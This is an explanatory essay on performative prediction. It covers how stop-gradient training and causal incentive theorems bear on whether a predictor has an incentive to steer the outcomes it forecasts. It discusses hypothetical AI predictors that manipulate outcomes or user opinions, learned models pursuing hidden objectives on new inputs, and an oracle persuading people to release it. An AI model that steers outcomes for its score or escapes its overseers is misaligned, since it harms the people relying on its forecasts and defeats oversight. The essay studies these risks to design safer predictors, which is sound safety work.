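# What causal incentive analysis guarantees about predictors trained with a stop-gradient

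## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and training that ignores the change

A prediction is performative when publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts. A forecast of light traffic on one road draws drivers there and makes the traffic heavier. A video platform that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, and the visitor is then more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the subject with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts must fail because people act on them and so change the economy.

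In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, found a way around Morgenstern's objection. If the chance of an event changes without sudden jumps as the published forecast changes, then at least one forecast equals the chance that results from publishing it. On a graph of the resulting chance against the forecast, both running from 0 to 1, the curve is unbroken from the left edge to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal. A forecast at that point is called a fixed point, and it is still correct after its own effect on the outcome is counted.

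Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues formalized it in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the model cannot affect the source of its data. In their setting, the source depends on which model is deployed, and the rest of the theory is unchanged.

### Loss, gradient descent and the Brier score

A predictor here is a trained system that takes a question and returns a forecast, usually a probability. Most current predictors are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how bad an output was. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the software computes the derivative of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as that weight increases, and moves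 the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The full set of derivatives is called the gradient.

The usual textbook loss for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, a forecast p has a loss of (p − y)². A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

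If the event has a fixed chance q, the expected Brier score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left-hand part is the forecaster's error, which is zero at p = q. The right-hand part measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecast cannot change it if q is fixed. Reporting the true chance is then the only way to get the lowest expected loss, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. If q depends on p, the forecaster can also reduce the right-hand part by making the event less uncertain.

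### A bank-run forecast

Take a newspaper that publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money together. Depositors read the paper, and suppose that the true chance of a run after publication is

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A forecast of p gives the event a probability of 0.2 + 0.6p, which rises from 0.2 at p = 0 to 0.8 at p = 1. The only fixed point is p = 0.5, where the forecast equals the probability. The newspaper example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They use a more complicated curve for their bank, but straight lines like this one in their simulations.

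The expected Brier score of a published forecast p is the loss if a run happens times the chance of a run, plus the loss if no run happens times the chance of none:

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

The loss is an upside-down parabola in p. It is 0.2 at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, so the only honest forecast gets the worst score.

Splitting the loss into error and uncertainty shows where the gain comes from. At p = 0.5 the error is zero and the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At p = 1 the true chance is 0.8, so the error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Moving from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.04 of error but removes 0.09 of uncertainty, because the event has become easier to predict. When the newspaper publishes 1, a run happens four times in five. Publishing 0 gets exactly the same Brier score with a run only one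 time in five, a difference that would matter a great deal to depositors.

A policy is the rule a system uses to turn inputs into outputs, and it is optimal if it attains the best expected score. If the score is L(p), an optimal policy for this bank publishes 0 or 1, not 0.5.

The mismatch between the fixed point and the best-scoring forecast is general, though its size varies. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point short of complete certainty, there is a reaction curve with that as its only fixed point, on which some other forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast on a randomly drawn smooth reaction curve is almost surely not a fixed point, unless it is at an extreme. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for yes-or-no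 events and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem within its model.

Whether the honest forecast scores best depends on the slope. With the fixed point still at 0.5 and a slope of a, the expected loss is 0.25 + (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5)², so the honest forecast is the best one when a is below 0.5 and the worst when a is above it. The bank's depositors, with a slope of 0.6, are just above that threshold. If the fixed point is not 0.5, the honest forecast may not score best even when the slope is small. With a fixed point of 0.3 and a slope of 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.23, and the true chance after publishing it is about 0.29. Weak influence therefore tends to bias the forecast modestly, while strong influence can push it to 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes and randomly drawn linear reactions. Over 948 cases, the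 best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the truth, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

### The two terms of the gradient

The forecast p enters the expected loss in two places. It sets the squared error for each outcome, and through the depositors it sets the chance of each outcome. Differentiating therefore gives two terms:

dL/dp = 2(p − f) + f′(1 − 2p),

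where f′ is the slope of the reaction, 0.6 here.

The left-hand term measures how the loss changes with the forecast when the chance of a run is held fixed, and it pulls p towards f. The right-hand term rewards the predictor for influencing whether a run happens. It measures how the loss changes with the chance of a run when the two possible penalties are held fixed. Its factor 1 − 2p equals (1 − p)² − p², the penalty if a run happens minus the penalty if it does not. When p is above one half, a run brings the smaller penalty, so anything that makes runs likelier lowers the expected loss.

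Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering", and the names suit the two terms. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) writes out the same split for models in general. It points out that the standard method of repeated gradient descent, which collects data under the current model and then updates as if those data were fixed, uses only the learning term. Izzo, Ying and Zou regard this as a defect because they want the lowest loss after deployment, so their algorithm estimates the steering term and adds it back. Writers on AI safety tend to want the steering term left out. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, describes prediction quality as a "legitimate" channel to a lower loss and influence as an "illegitimate" one, and treats optimising only the former as a kind of stop-gradient.

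A stop-gradient is an instruction to the training software to use the value of some quantity but to treat it as a constant when computing derivatives. The common libraries supply it as a single command. Applied to f(p), it deletes the steering term and leaves 2(p − f). For the bank, the numbers are these:

| Forecast p | True chance f(p) | Expected loss | Learning term | Steering term | Full derivative |
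|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.2000 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.2000 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Gradient descent moves the forecast in the direction opposite to the sign of the derivative. Except at 0.5, the steering term is larger than the learning term and has the opposite sign, so descent on the full derivative moves the forecast away from the truth.

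Suppose both kinds of training start at p = 0.6, and each step is half the derivative. Under the full gradient, the forecast moves to 0.62, 0.644 and 0.673. Its distance from 0.5 grows by a fifth at every step, and it reaches 1 on the ninth. From 0.4, it would reach 0 just as quickly. The full derivative is zero at 0.5, but any small deviation from that point grows. Under the stop-gradient, the forecast moves to 0.56, 0.536 and 0.522. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks by two fifths at every step, and after ten steps it is within a thousandth of 0.5.

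Stop-gradient training does not always settle like this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a theorem that repeated retraining converges if the data react weakly enough relative to the curvature of the loss. For the Brier score and a forecast that is adjusted directly, the condition is that the slope of the reaction stays below 1, which holds for the bank. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case that does not meet the condition. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is self-consistent, because the reaction jumps at the threshold. Gradient descent keeps moving the forecast back and forth across 70%. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, at which patients don't get the extra care and mortality is highest.

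Even here, stop-gradient training can produce forecasts that are right on average, though each one is wrong. If the forecast hovers around 70%, the upward and downward pushes must balance, which happens when roughly two forecasts in seven fall above the threshold. Average mortality is then 70%, matching the average forecast. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) recounts a more general result of this sort, a proof by Farina and Perdomo that online gradient descent, among other common methods, reaches a randomised form of stability however the data react to the model.

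### Honest forecasts and good outcomes

Stop-gradient training brings the bank's forecast to 0.5, and with that forecast the bank suffers a run half the time. A false forecast of zero would have cut the chance of a run to 0.2. Removing the steering term therefore makes the forecast accurate but doesn't make its effects good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) finds the same in a much more general setting, where forecasts that shape outcomes and still match the observed frequencies can always be found efficiently but are not always desirable.

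The stop-gradient also does not make the forecast less influential. Depositors react to a forecast of 0.5 as they would to the same forecast from any other source. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that influence should not be removed, since people consult a forecaster so that its answer will influence them. On this view, the worry is a forecaster that picks its answer for its effect. A different remedy, the counterfactual objective, scores a forecast on what would have happened if nobody had read it.

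### From the training signal to the trained network

Most predictors get the stop-gradient without an added command. If the newspaper's system publishes p, waits, and records whether a run took place, the outcome y arrives as a 0 or 1. The derivative of (p − y)² is then 2(p − y), which averages to 2(p − f) over the possible outcomes. The steering term never appears, because the forecast affects the outcome through the depositors' behavior, which the software cannot differentiate. Oesterheld and colleagues work this out in an appendix. They also note that the missing term easily comes back. If the newspaper tried many forecasts, recorded each one's average score and published the best scorer, it would end up at 0 or 1, although no one had written down a steering term. The same would happen if a developer tested several training methods and kept the one with the best accumulated score.

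The bank example also has only one adjustable number, the forecast. In a neural network, each weight receives the derivative above multiplied by that weight's effect on the forecast, so deleting the steering term removes one consistent pressure on every weight for every question in the training set. Theorems about causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect with special nodes for a system's decision and its score, specify exactly what this removes from the objective. But they describe optimal policies, while an actual network is the result of finite training, and people will ask it questions that were not in the training set.

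Some current proposals for safe AI depend on how much that difference matters. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a safety case for a "Scientist AI", a predictor whose training never rewards it for the real-world consequences of its answers. The nonprofit calls this property consequence invariance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Yoshua Bengio, gives the full argument and concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero says this formal case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

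The researchers who raise doubts accept the arithmetic. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that even if training sets the right incentives on the training examples, the learned model may pursue another objective on new ones. Hudson lists ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence on events even though no gradient passes through that influence. For instance, a model might search over possible forecasts and choose by expected score, or it might be trained only on historical records and then deployed where its forecasts do change events. In the bank example, a network could publish 0.5 throughout training because that is the correct forecast or because it serves some other objective, and the loss would be the same in both cases. The stop-gradient changes the training signal, but the bank-run arithmetic cannot show whether that change settles what the trained network does.

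## What the incentive theorem proves

The bank-run arithmetic depends on one reaction curve and one loss. The incentive theorem gives a test that needs only a diagram of which quantities affect which. The test determines whether a system's effect on a given quantity could change the system's score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) started with a somewhat different notion of incentive, which *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) narrowed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the theorem its present form. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), contains a longer version with a reworked proof and some new concepts.

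### The bank run as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each one, a function that computes its value from other variables and its own random draw. For the bank, the variables are the forecast P and the outcome Y. The depositors' random draw E is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a run happens (Y = 1) whenever E is below 0.2 + 0.6P. The chance of a run is then 0.2 + 0.6P, as before.

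Writing the chance this way lets us compare two forecasts on the same day. Whatever the newspaper publishes, a run happens if E is 0.1 and doesn't happen if E is 0.9. If E is 0.5, a run happens after a forecast of 1 but not after a forecast of 0, so the newspaper's choice determines whether there is a run.

An intervention replaces the function that normally computes a variable with a chosen value and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Y_d is the outcome under an intervention that sets the forecast to d. This outcome can differ from what happens on days when the newspaper published d, because the newspaper may have chosen d for reasons that also affect depositors.

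A model's diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable computed from it, and no loops. The random draws must be independent. If something hidden affects two variables, the modeller must add it to the diagram as a variable.

A causal influence diagram adds two kinds of node. Utility nodes hold the score. A decision node has no function until someone supplies a policy, and the arrows into it come from variables whose values are available to the system when it decides. Carey and colleagues call those values the decision context. Supplying a policy turns the diagram back into an ordinary structural causal model, so counterfactual questions have definite answers. For the bank, the decision is the forecast and the utility is −(P − Y)², the Brier score with its sign flipped so that higher is better. The diagram's three arrows run from forecast to outcome, from outcome to score, and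 from forecast to score.

### Taking the outcome from one forecast and the score from another

The forecast affects the score directly and through the outcome. Testing whether the route through the outcome matters requires changing the forecast along that route while holding the direct route fixed. The nested counterfactual U_{Y_d} is used for this. For a given random draw, Y_d is the outcome that would have occurred under an alternative forecast d. U_{Y_d} is the score for the same draw when the outcome is set to Y_d and the forecast is the one the policy actually publishes.

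Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives in a blog post by imagining that the system has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable of interest, and the other affects it in every other way. The system has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if changing the first copy changes utility.

The formal definition, which Carey's thesis extends from single variables to sets of them, is that there is an instrumental control incentive on X in a decision context c if, for all optimal policies π*,

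E[U with X set to X_d | c] ≠ E[U | c],

where both expectations are taken under π*. The formula in the thesis does not specify how to choose d. The 2020 version does: for every optimal policy there must be at least one context and one alternative decision for which the two sides differ.

In the bank example, always publishing 1 is optimal, with an expected score of −0.2. If the forecast stays at 1 but the outcome is what it would have been under a forecast of 0, the chance of a run is only 0.2 and the expected score falls to −0.8. Always publishing 0 is also optimal, and by symmetry its score falls from −0.2 to −0.8 if the outcome comes from a forecast of 1. The definition covers every optimal policy, including randomised ones. A newspaper that publishes 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise also averages −0.2. If the outcome always comes from a forecast of 0, its average is −0.2 − 0.6m, which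 is lower unless m = 0, the case of always publishing 0 covered above. Every optimal policy's score therefore depends on the policy's effect on the run, so the incentive exists.

Other reaction curves give different results:

| Chance of a run after forecast p | Optimal forecast | Expected score | Score with the outcome from forecast 0 | Score with the outcome from forecast 1 | Incentive on the outcome? |
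|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 1 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.80 | Yes |
| 0.24 + 0.2p | about 0.233 | −0.207 | −0.182 | −0.289 | Yes |
| 0.4 + 0.2p | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | No |
| 0.25 + 0.5p | any, e.g. 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | No |
| 0.25 + 0.5p | any, e.g. 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | No |

With the curve 0.24 + 0.2p, taking the outcome from a forecast of 0 improves the score. This still counts as an incentive, because the definition only requires the score to change, whether up or down. The newspaper would not necessarily gain by actually publishing 0, since that would also change the score through the direct route, making it −0.24.

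With the curve 0.4 + 0.2p, the best forecast is 0.5, which loses 0.25 whether or not a run happens. The newspaper influences the run, and the run affects the score of almost every forecast it could publish, but there is no incentive in the formal sense because this influence doesn't change the score of the best forecast.

On the curve 0.25 + 0.5p, all forecasts have the same expected score. A newspaper that always publishes 1 is optimal, but it would do much worse without its influence over depositors. A newspaper that always publishes 0.5 is also optimal, and its score does not depend on that influence. Under the definition, an incentive exists only if it is present for all optimal policies, so the second newspaper is enough to give the result "no incentive". A model with no instrumental control incentive can therefore still have an optimal policy that relies on steering. The theorem gives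 a stronger guarantee when the diagram itself rules the incentive out.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with those arrows has the incentive. A directed path follows every arrow forwards. X may be the utility node at the end of the path, so the score itself meets the condition if the decision affects it.

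The "only if" half, which logicians call soundness, is the half that matters for safety. If the diagram has no path from the decision through X to the score, then it must lack a path from the decision to X, a path from X to the score, or both. If it had both, they would join into one path, because the diagram has no loops.

Suppose all the random draws are fixed. If the model has no route from the decision to X, then X has the same value under the alternative decision d as it had before, because changing the decision can only change variables downstream of it. Forcing X to that value therefore leaves the score unchanged. If the model has a route from the decision to X but none from X to the score, forcing X to a different value can't change the score, because the score isn't downstream of X. In both cases the nested counterfactual equals the ordinary score for every possible set of draws,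 so the averages are equal too.

The step about changes spreading only downstream rests on a lemma that Carey and colleagues take from Galles and Pearl. The proof goes through the variables in causal order. Each variable is computed from its parents and its own random draw, so if no parent has changed, the variable cannot have changed either.

Carey's thesis proves the result for a set of variables. This takes slightly more care than the proof for a single variable, because the decision might affect one member of the set while a different member affects the score. The proof first discards the members that the decision cannot affect, because their values stay the same. The remaining members are downstream of the decision, so by assumption they have no path to the score, and changing them all together does not affect it.

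This argument doesn't assume that the policy is optimal, although the definition mentions only optimal policies. It also holds for a policy that publishes random numbers, a half-trained network or a predictor with aims of its own, as long as the diagram describes how the software computes the score. When the path is missing, no policy's score can depend on its effect through X, so the odd case with the curve 0.25 + 0.5p can't arise.

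Completeness, the "if" half of the theorem, is proved by constructing a model with an incentive on X. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The score then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy always chooses 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, that 0 is copied along the path to the score, which falls from 1 to 0. There is therefore an incentive on X.

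The theorem also proves that no better test is possible from the arrows alone, because any rule that cleared more diagrams would clear one that has a model with the incentive. It does not show that a particular system with such a path has the incentive, and the bank with the curve 0.4 + 0.2p has the path without the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 that such exceptions are probably rare. They cited Christopher Meek's 1995 proof that variables which a causal graph allows to be dependent are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and thought it could likely be adapted. Their suggestion seems plausible for the bank, where moving the fixed point away from 0.5 brings the incentive back. But the thesis, five years later, still lists the question as open.

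### Cutting the path from the outcome to the score

Suppose the training software uses a counterfactual objective, which scores the forecast on the outcome had nobody read it. Suppose also that a bank run happens on unread days when E is below 0.3. The draw E now affects both the real outcome and the unread outcome, so it needs its own node in the diagram, which might be labelled "depositors' mood". The forecast has arrows to the real outcome and the score, and the unread outcome has an arrow to the score. No path leads from the real outcome to the score, so the theorem rules out an incentive on the real outcome.

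The optimal forecast is now 0.3, with an expected score of −0.21. Replacing the real outcome with the one that a forecast of 1 would have caused would not change the score on any day. A newspaper that always published 1 would score −0.7, whatever happened to the bank. Methods that cut paths in this way are called path-specific objectives, and they differ in what they substitute for the real outcome.

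The guarantee applies only to the score. The arrow from the forecast to the real outcome remains, so after the newspaper publishes 0.3, the real chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

### Wanting control and having it

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues defined incentives using the value of control, an older idea from decision analysis. A variable has positive value of control if the system could get a higher expected score by choosing that variable's value. Shachter and Heckerman imagine a wizard who offers to set the variable for a fee, and the value of control is the highest fee worth paying. Everitt and colleagues call a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". They prove that a diagram admits one on X if and only if a directed path leads from X to a utility node, after removing arrows into the decision from observations that could not help it. This result holds whether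 or not the decision can affect X.

The intervention incentive is too broad for predicting behavior. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would win if its opponent resigned at once. It therefore has an intervention incentive on the resignation, whether or not any of its moves could cause one. Their main example is a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Controlling either student illness or attendance would help the lecturer, but of the two, the decision affects only attendance. Under the newer definition, there is therefore a control incentive on attendance but not on illness.

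The newspaper with the cut score shows the same difference. It would gain from controlling the unread outcome, because certainty about that outcome would raise the score from −0.21 to 0. But no arrow leads from the forecast to the unread outcome, so there is no instrumental control incentive. It would gain nothing from controlling the real outcome, which no longer enters the score. Under the original score, it would gain from controlling the real outcome, and its forecast can affect that outcome.

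In 2019, Everitt and colleagues analysed a self-fulfilling forecast in which a respected question-answering system predicts a company's bankruptcy, scaring off investors and making the prediction come true. They examined Stuart Armstrong's proposal to flip a coin each time and either read the answer and give no reward, or reward the answer without reading it. Because they had only the concept of value of control, they had to describe the two modes separately. When people read the answer, influencing the outcome can't increase the system's reward. When nobody reads it, influence would be useful, but the system has no way to exert it. Under the 2021 definition, neither mode creates an instrumental control incentive, because each lacks part of the path from the answer through the company's fate to the reward.

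### Influence as a side effect

The standard example in these papers is a recommender system that chooses posts to show a user and is scored on the user's clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on. They propose scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Carey's thesis instead uses counterfactual clicks, those the user would give after seeing inert posts that change nobody's opinions. In both redesigns, the posts no longer affect the score through the user's opinions.

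Posts still change opinions after the redesign. Carey points out that the most persuasive videos may also be the ones the user would have wanted to click on anyway, in which case a system with no incentive to change the user's opinions still changes them. The thesis leaves open whether opinions are robust to such unintended influence.

To describe such cases, Carey adds the impact incentive. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than some threshold away from its value under a baseline policy, using a chosen measure of distance. The reason for the movement doesn't matter. The graphical test is easier to meet. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if the decision has a directed path to X and a directed path to the score, and these paths can be entirely separate.

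The newspaper with the cut score meets this test. A baseline newspaper that always publishes 0 causes a run on days when E is below 0.2. The optimal forecast under the cut score is 0.3, which causes a run when E is below 0.38. So on 18% of days, the optimal forecast causes a run that the baseline would not. Any useful score depends on the forecast, and any forecast that people read and act on affects the outcome, so changing the score cannot stop a published forecast from meeting the impact test. That would require keeping the forecast from its readers.

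One could instead add a penalty to the score for moving the run rate away from a baseline, as some researchers have proposed for AI systems in general. Carey notes that because the penalty depends on the variable it protects, it creates a new path from the decision through that variable to the score, and so possibly an instrumental control incentive. The newspaper would then try to control whether the bank survives, if only to keep the run rate near its baseline. Cutting the path suits a designer who objects to deliberate manipulation but can accept some drift, while a penalty suits one who knows what value the variable should have and wants the system to keep it there.

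The thesis also connects the incentive to intent, meaning whether a system chose an action because of a certain effect. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had proposed a test of intent that gives the effect to a worse policy and checks whether that policy then does as well as the chosen one. Carey adds the reverse test, which takes the effect away from the chosen policy and checks whether it then does as badly as the worse one. The two tests disagree about the bank run. Publishing 1 scores −0.2, and the honest forecast of 0.5 scores −0.25. If the newspaper publishes 1 but the outcome arises as it would under 0.5, the score drops to −0.5, which is worse than honesty, so by Carey's test the newspaper intends to influence the run. By the older test it does not, at least compared with 0.5, because the honest forecast scores −0.25 whatever happens. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical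 criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so cutting the path removes both.

### Conditions on the result

The 2020 definition counts only decision contexts with positive probability. A context that never occurs contributes nothing to the expected score, so an optimal policy can do anything in it. For example, if the model gives zero probability to questions about foreign banks, a newspaper could publish the best forecast on every question that does occur, publish anything at all about foreign banks, and still be optimal. The soundness proof covers those questions too, but it guarantees little about them, because it shows that steering could not raise a score and those questions may have no score.

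The definition also covers only one decision, and a predictor makes many. Carey gives the example of a two-digit combination lock that opens at 9, 9, where the second digit affects the result only if the first is 9. An incentive at one decision can therefore depend on the policy at another. The thesis distinguishes four versions of a multi-decision incentive, according to whether it holds for some or all policies, and for optimal policies or policies in general. One can rule out all four at once by treating every other decision as an ordinary variable and applying the single-decision graphical test to the resulting diagram.

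That diagram must include effects across time. Suppose the newspaper forecasts the same bank's fortunes every day, and each day's score uses the outcome that would have followed if nobody had read that day's forecast. People still read today's forecast, which may weaken the bank and so change the outcome used in tomorrow's score. If training credits today's forecast with tomorrow's score as well as today's, the diagram again contains a path from the forecast through the real outcome to the score.

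A path may also come back through a proxy. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if other variables act as proxies for it. Their click-prediction remedy works only if the predictions do not already include the effect of changed opinions, so they suggest learning the predictions by showing each user a single post. A newspaper would have the same problem if it estimated what happens when nobody reads its forecasts from days when people had read them.

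The test shows whether an incentive exists, but not how strong it is. It finds one for the bank with the curve 0.24 + 0.2p, where the best forecast is only about 0.05 from the truth, just as it does for the original bank. Causal influence diagrams suit systems that follow causal decision theory, choosing by what their decisions would cause, and Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that not all agents reason this way. They also noted that incentives often depend as much on a system's beliefs as on how things really are. A diagram of the real training process might show no path through the outcome while the predictor's own model of that process contains one. They called their assumption of perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic", but defended it as a limit that more intelligent systems approach.

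The analysis can also fail when there are other agents. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common arrangement in machine learning in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict the reward for each action. The actor's only objective is a high score from the critic. In the actor's own diagram, the state of the world is not on a path to that score, yet the actor behaves as though it were trying to control the state.

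Carey gives a related example, which he credits to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner estimates the reward for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If a diagram shows the whole learner as an agent that seeks reward, the future state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, and an incentive to influence that state is possible. If the diagram shows only the part that picks the highest estimate, the future state is a side effect and the incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same system, and Carey concludes that any harmful influence may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective. He hopes for more principled ways to decide what counts as a decision, but reports that the existing ones are also sensitive to modelling choices.

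The newspaper that publishes whichever forecast has the best logged average is a simple Q-learner. If a causal diagram shows only its final choice, scored by the logged averages, no path from the choice to the score passes through the run. The theorem then correctly concludes that the newspaper, which publishes 0 or 1, has no instrumental control incentive on the run. But the logged averages depend on how often runs followed past forecasts, and a diagram that starts after the log is complete leaves that out.

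## What each way of cutting the path does to the objective

If no path runs from the forecast through the outcome to the score, then by the theorem the predictor has no incentive to control the outcome. Proposals for removing that path still score the forecast, but they compare it with something it can't affect instead of the real outcome. The choice of replacement determines which number the predictor learns to publish.

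### Stop-gradients and repeated retraining

A stop-gradient doesn't translate directly into a diagram, because it only tells the software how to compute an update and doesn't define a score. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that no function can equal its input everywhere and also have a slope of zero everywhere. A diagram of a whole training run therefore has no utility node for the stop-gradient.

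A single round of training does have a diagram. Suppose the newspaper published a forecast r yesterday, and the software now looks for the forecast p that would have scored best on yesterday's outcome. Perdomo and colleagues write the loss as a function of both forecasts, the one that produced the data and the one under evaluation. For the Brier score it is

(p − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The new forecast, p, appears only in the error. The uncertainty depends on r, which the newspaper has already published. In this round's diagram, yesterday's outcome has an arrow to the score, but p has no arrow to that outcome. p does have an arrow to tomorrow's outcome, which has no arrow to the score. The theorem therefore rules out an incentive on either outcome, as long as this round gets no credit for later scores.

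Training stops changing the forecast when the forecast that produced the latest data is also the best forecast for those data. Treutlein and Hudson prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, this happens exactly at the fixed points. They also describe the situation as a game in which one player picks the forecast that scores best given a belief about the chance of the event, and the other picks the belief that matches what the forecast would cause. If the two move simultaneously, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the other player's response, it optimizes the full score again, and the bank's forecast goes to 0 or 1.

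The stop-gradient cuts the path only in the update rule, so changing that rule can bring the steering term back even if the data stay the same. A policy-gradient method tries varied forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely, so its average update includes the steering term. Publishing the forecast with the best past score also brings the term back.

Perdomo and colleagues also give the condition under which repeated retraining settles down. It is

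ε < γ/β,

where ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When that number is below 1, models from different starting points approach one another and end at the same stable model. For the Brier score, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the slope of the reaction, which is where the earlier requirement of a slope below 1 comes from. The bank's distance from 0.5 shrinks to 0.6 of its previous value with every retraining.

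Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions fails. With a linear loss, for example, it can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data react. Small gradient steps can converge in some cases where full retraining doesn't. If a forecast is self-defeating, with a slope of −1.5 at its fixed point, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but Treutlein and Hudson's local convergence theorem covers small steps for any slope below 1, however negative.

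Neural networks do not meet the curvature condition because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) requires curvature only in the network's predictions, but makes a stronger assumption about how smoothly the data react. Under these assumptions, retraining converges to a classifier with unique predictions, or to a small neighborhood of one if the set of functions the network can represent is not convex.

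### Two correct forecasts

The bank example has only one fixed point, so it overstates how far the stop-gradient determines the forecast. Suppose instead that depositors ignore any forecast below 0.5, so that the chance of a run is 0.30, and panic at any forecast of 0.5 or more, so that it is 0.95. Then 0.30 and 0.95 are both fixed points, and either forecast would be accurate if a newspaper published it.

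If stop-gradient training starts with the newspaper predicting a run with probability 0.4, the observed run rate is 0.30 and the prediction moves down to it. If it starts at 0.6, the observed rate is 0.95 and the prediction moves up to it. Neither case has an instrumental control incentive, because the outcome in every round is data already collected. The starting prediction still determines whether runs happen 30% or 95% of the time.

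Under the full score, the expected loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.30 and 0.0475 for 0.95, because a near-certain run is easier to predict. An optimal policy therefore publishes 0.95 and has an incentive to influence the run. The stop-gradient removes the preference for 0.95 without adding one for 0.30, so the starting point determines which forecast the predictor settles on. Treutlein and Hudson accept this, and regard such a predictor as safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point is likely to be safe.

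The account above assumes that each update uses the average outcome. Suppose instead that the forecast moves a tenth of the way towards each day's result, 1 for a run and 0 for none. A forecast of 0.30 crosses the threshold after four runs in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 120. A forecast of 0.95 falls back below the threshold only after seven days in a row without a run, which has a probability below one in a billion. Over a long enough training run, the forecast will almost certainly end up near 0.95 and stay there.

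No single update rewards the newspaper for causing runs. The forecast ends up at the more predictable fixed point because outcomes there vary less and seldom dislodge it. Smaller update steps make the move to that point much rarer, so it results from noisy training rather than from the objective. The theorem concerns the objective, so it cannot rule this out.

### Scoring on days when nobody reads the forecast

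The counterfactual objective replaces the outcome with one that no forecast has influenced. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a procedure for this. Armstrong and O'Rourke define an oracle as an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

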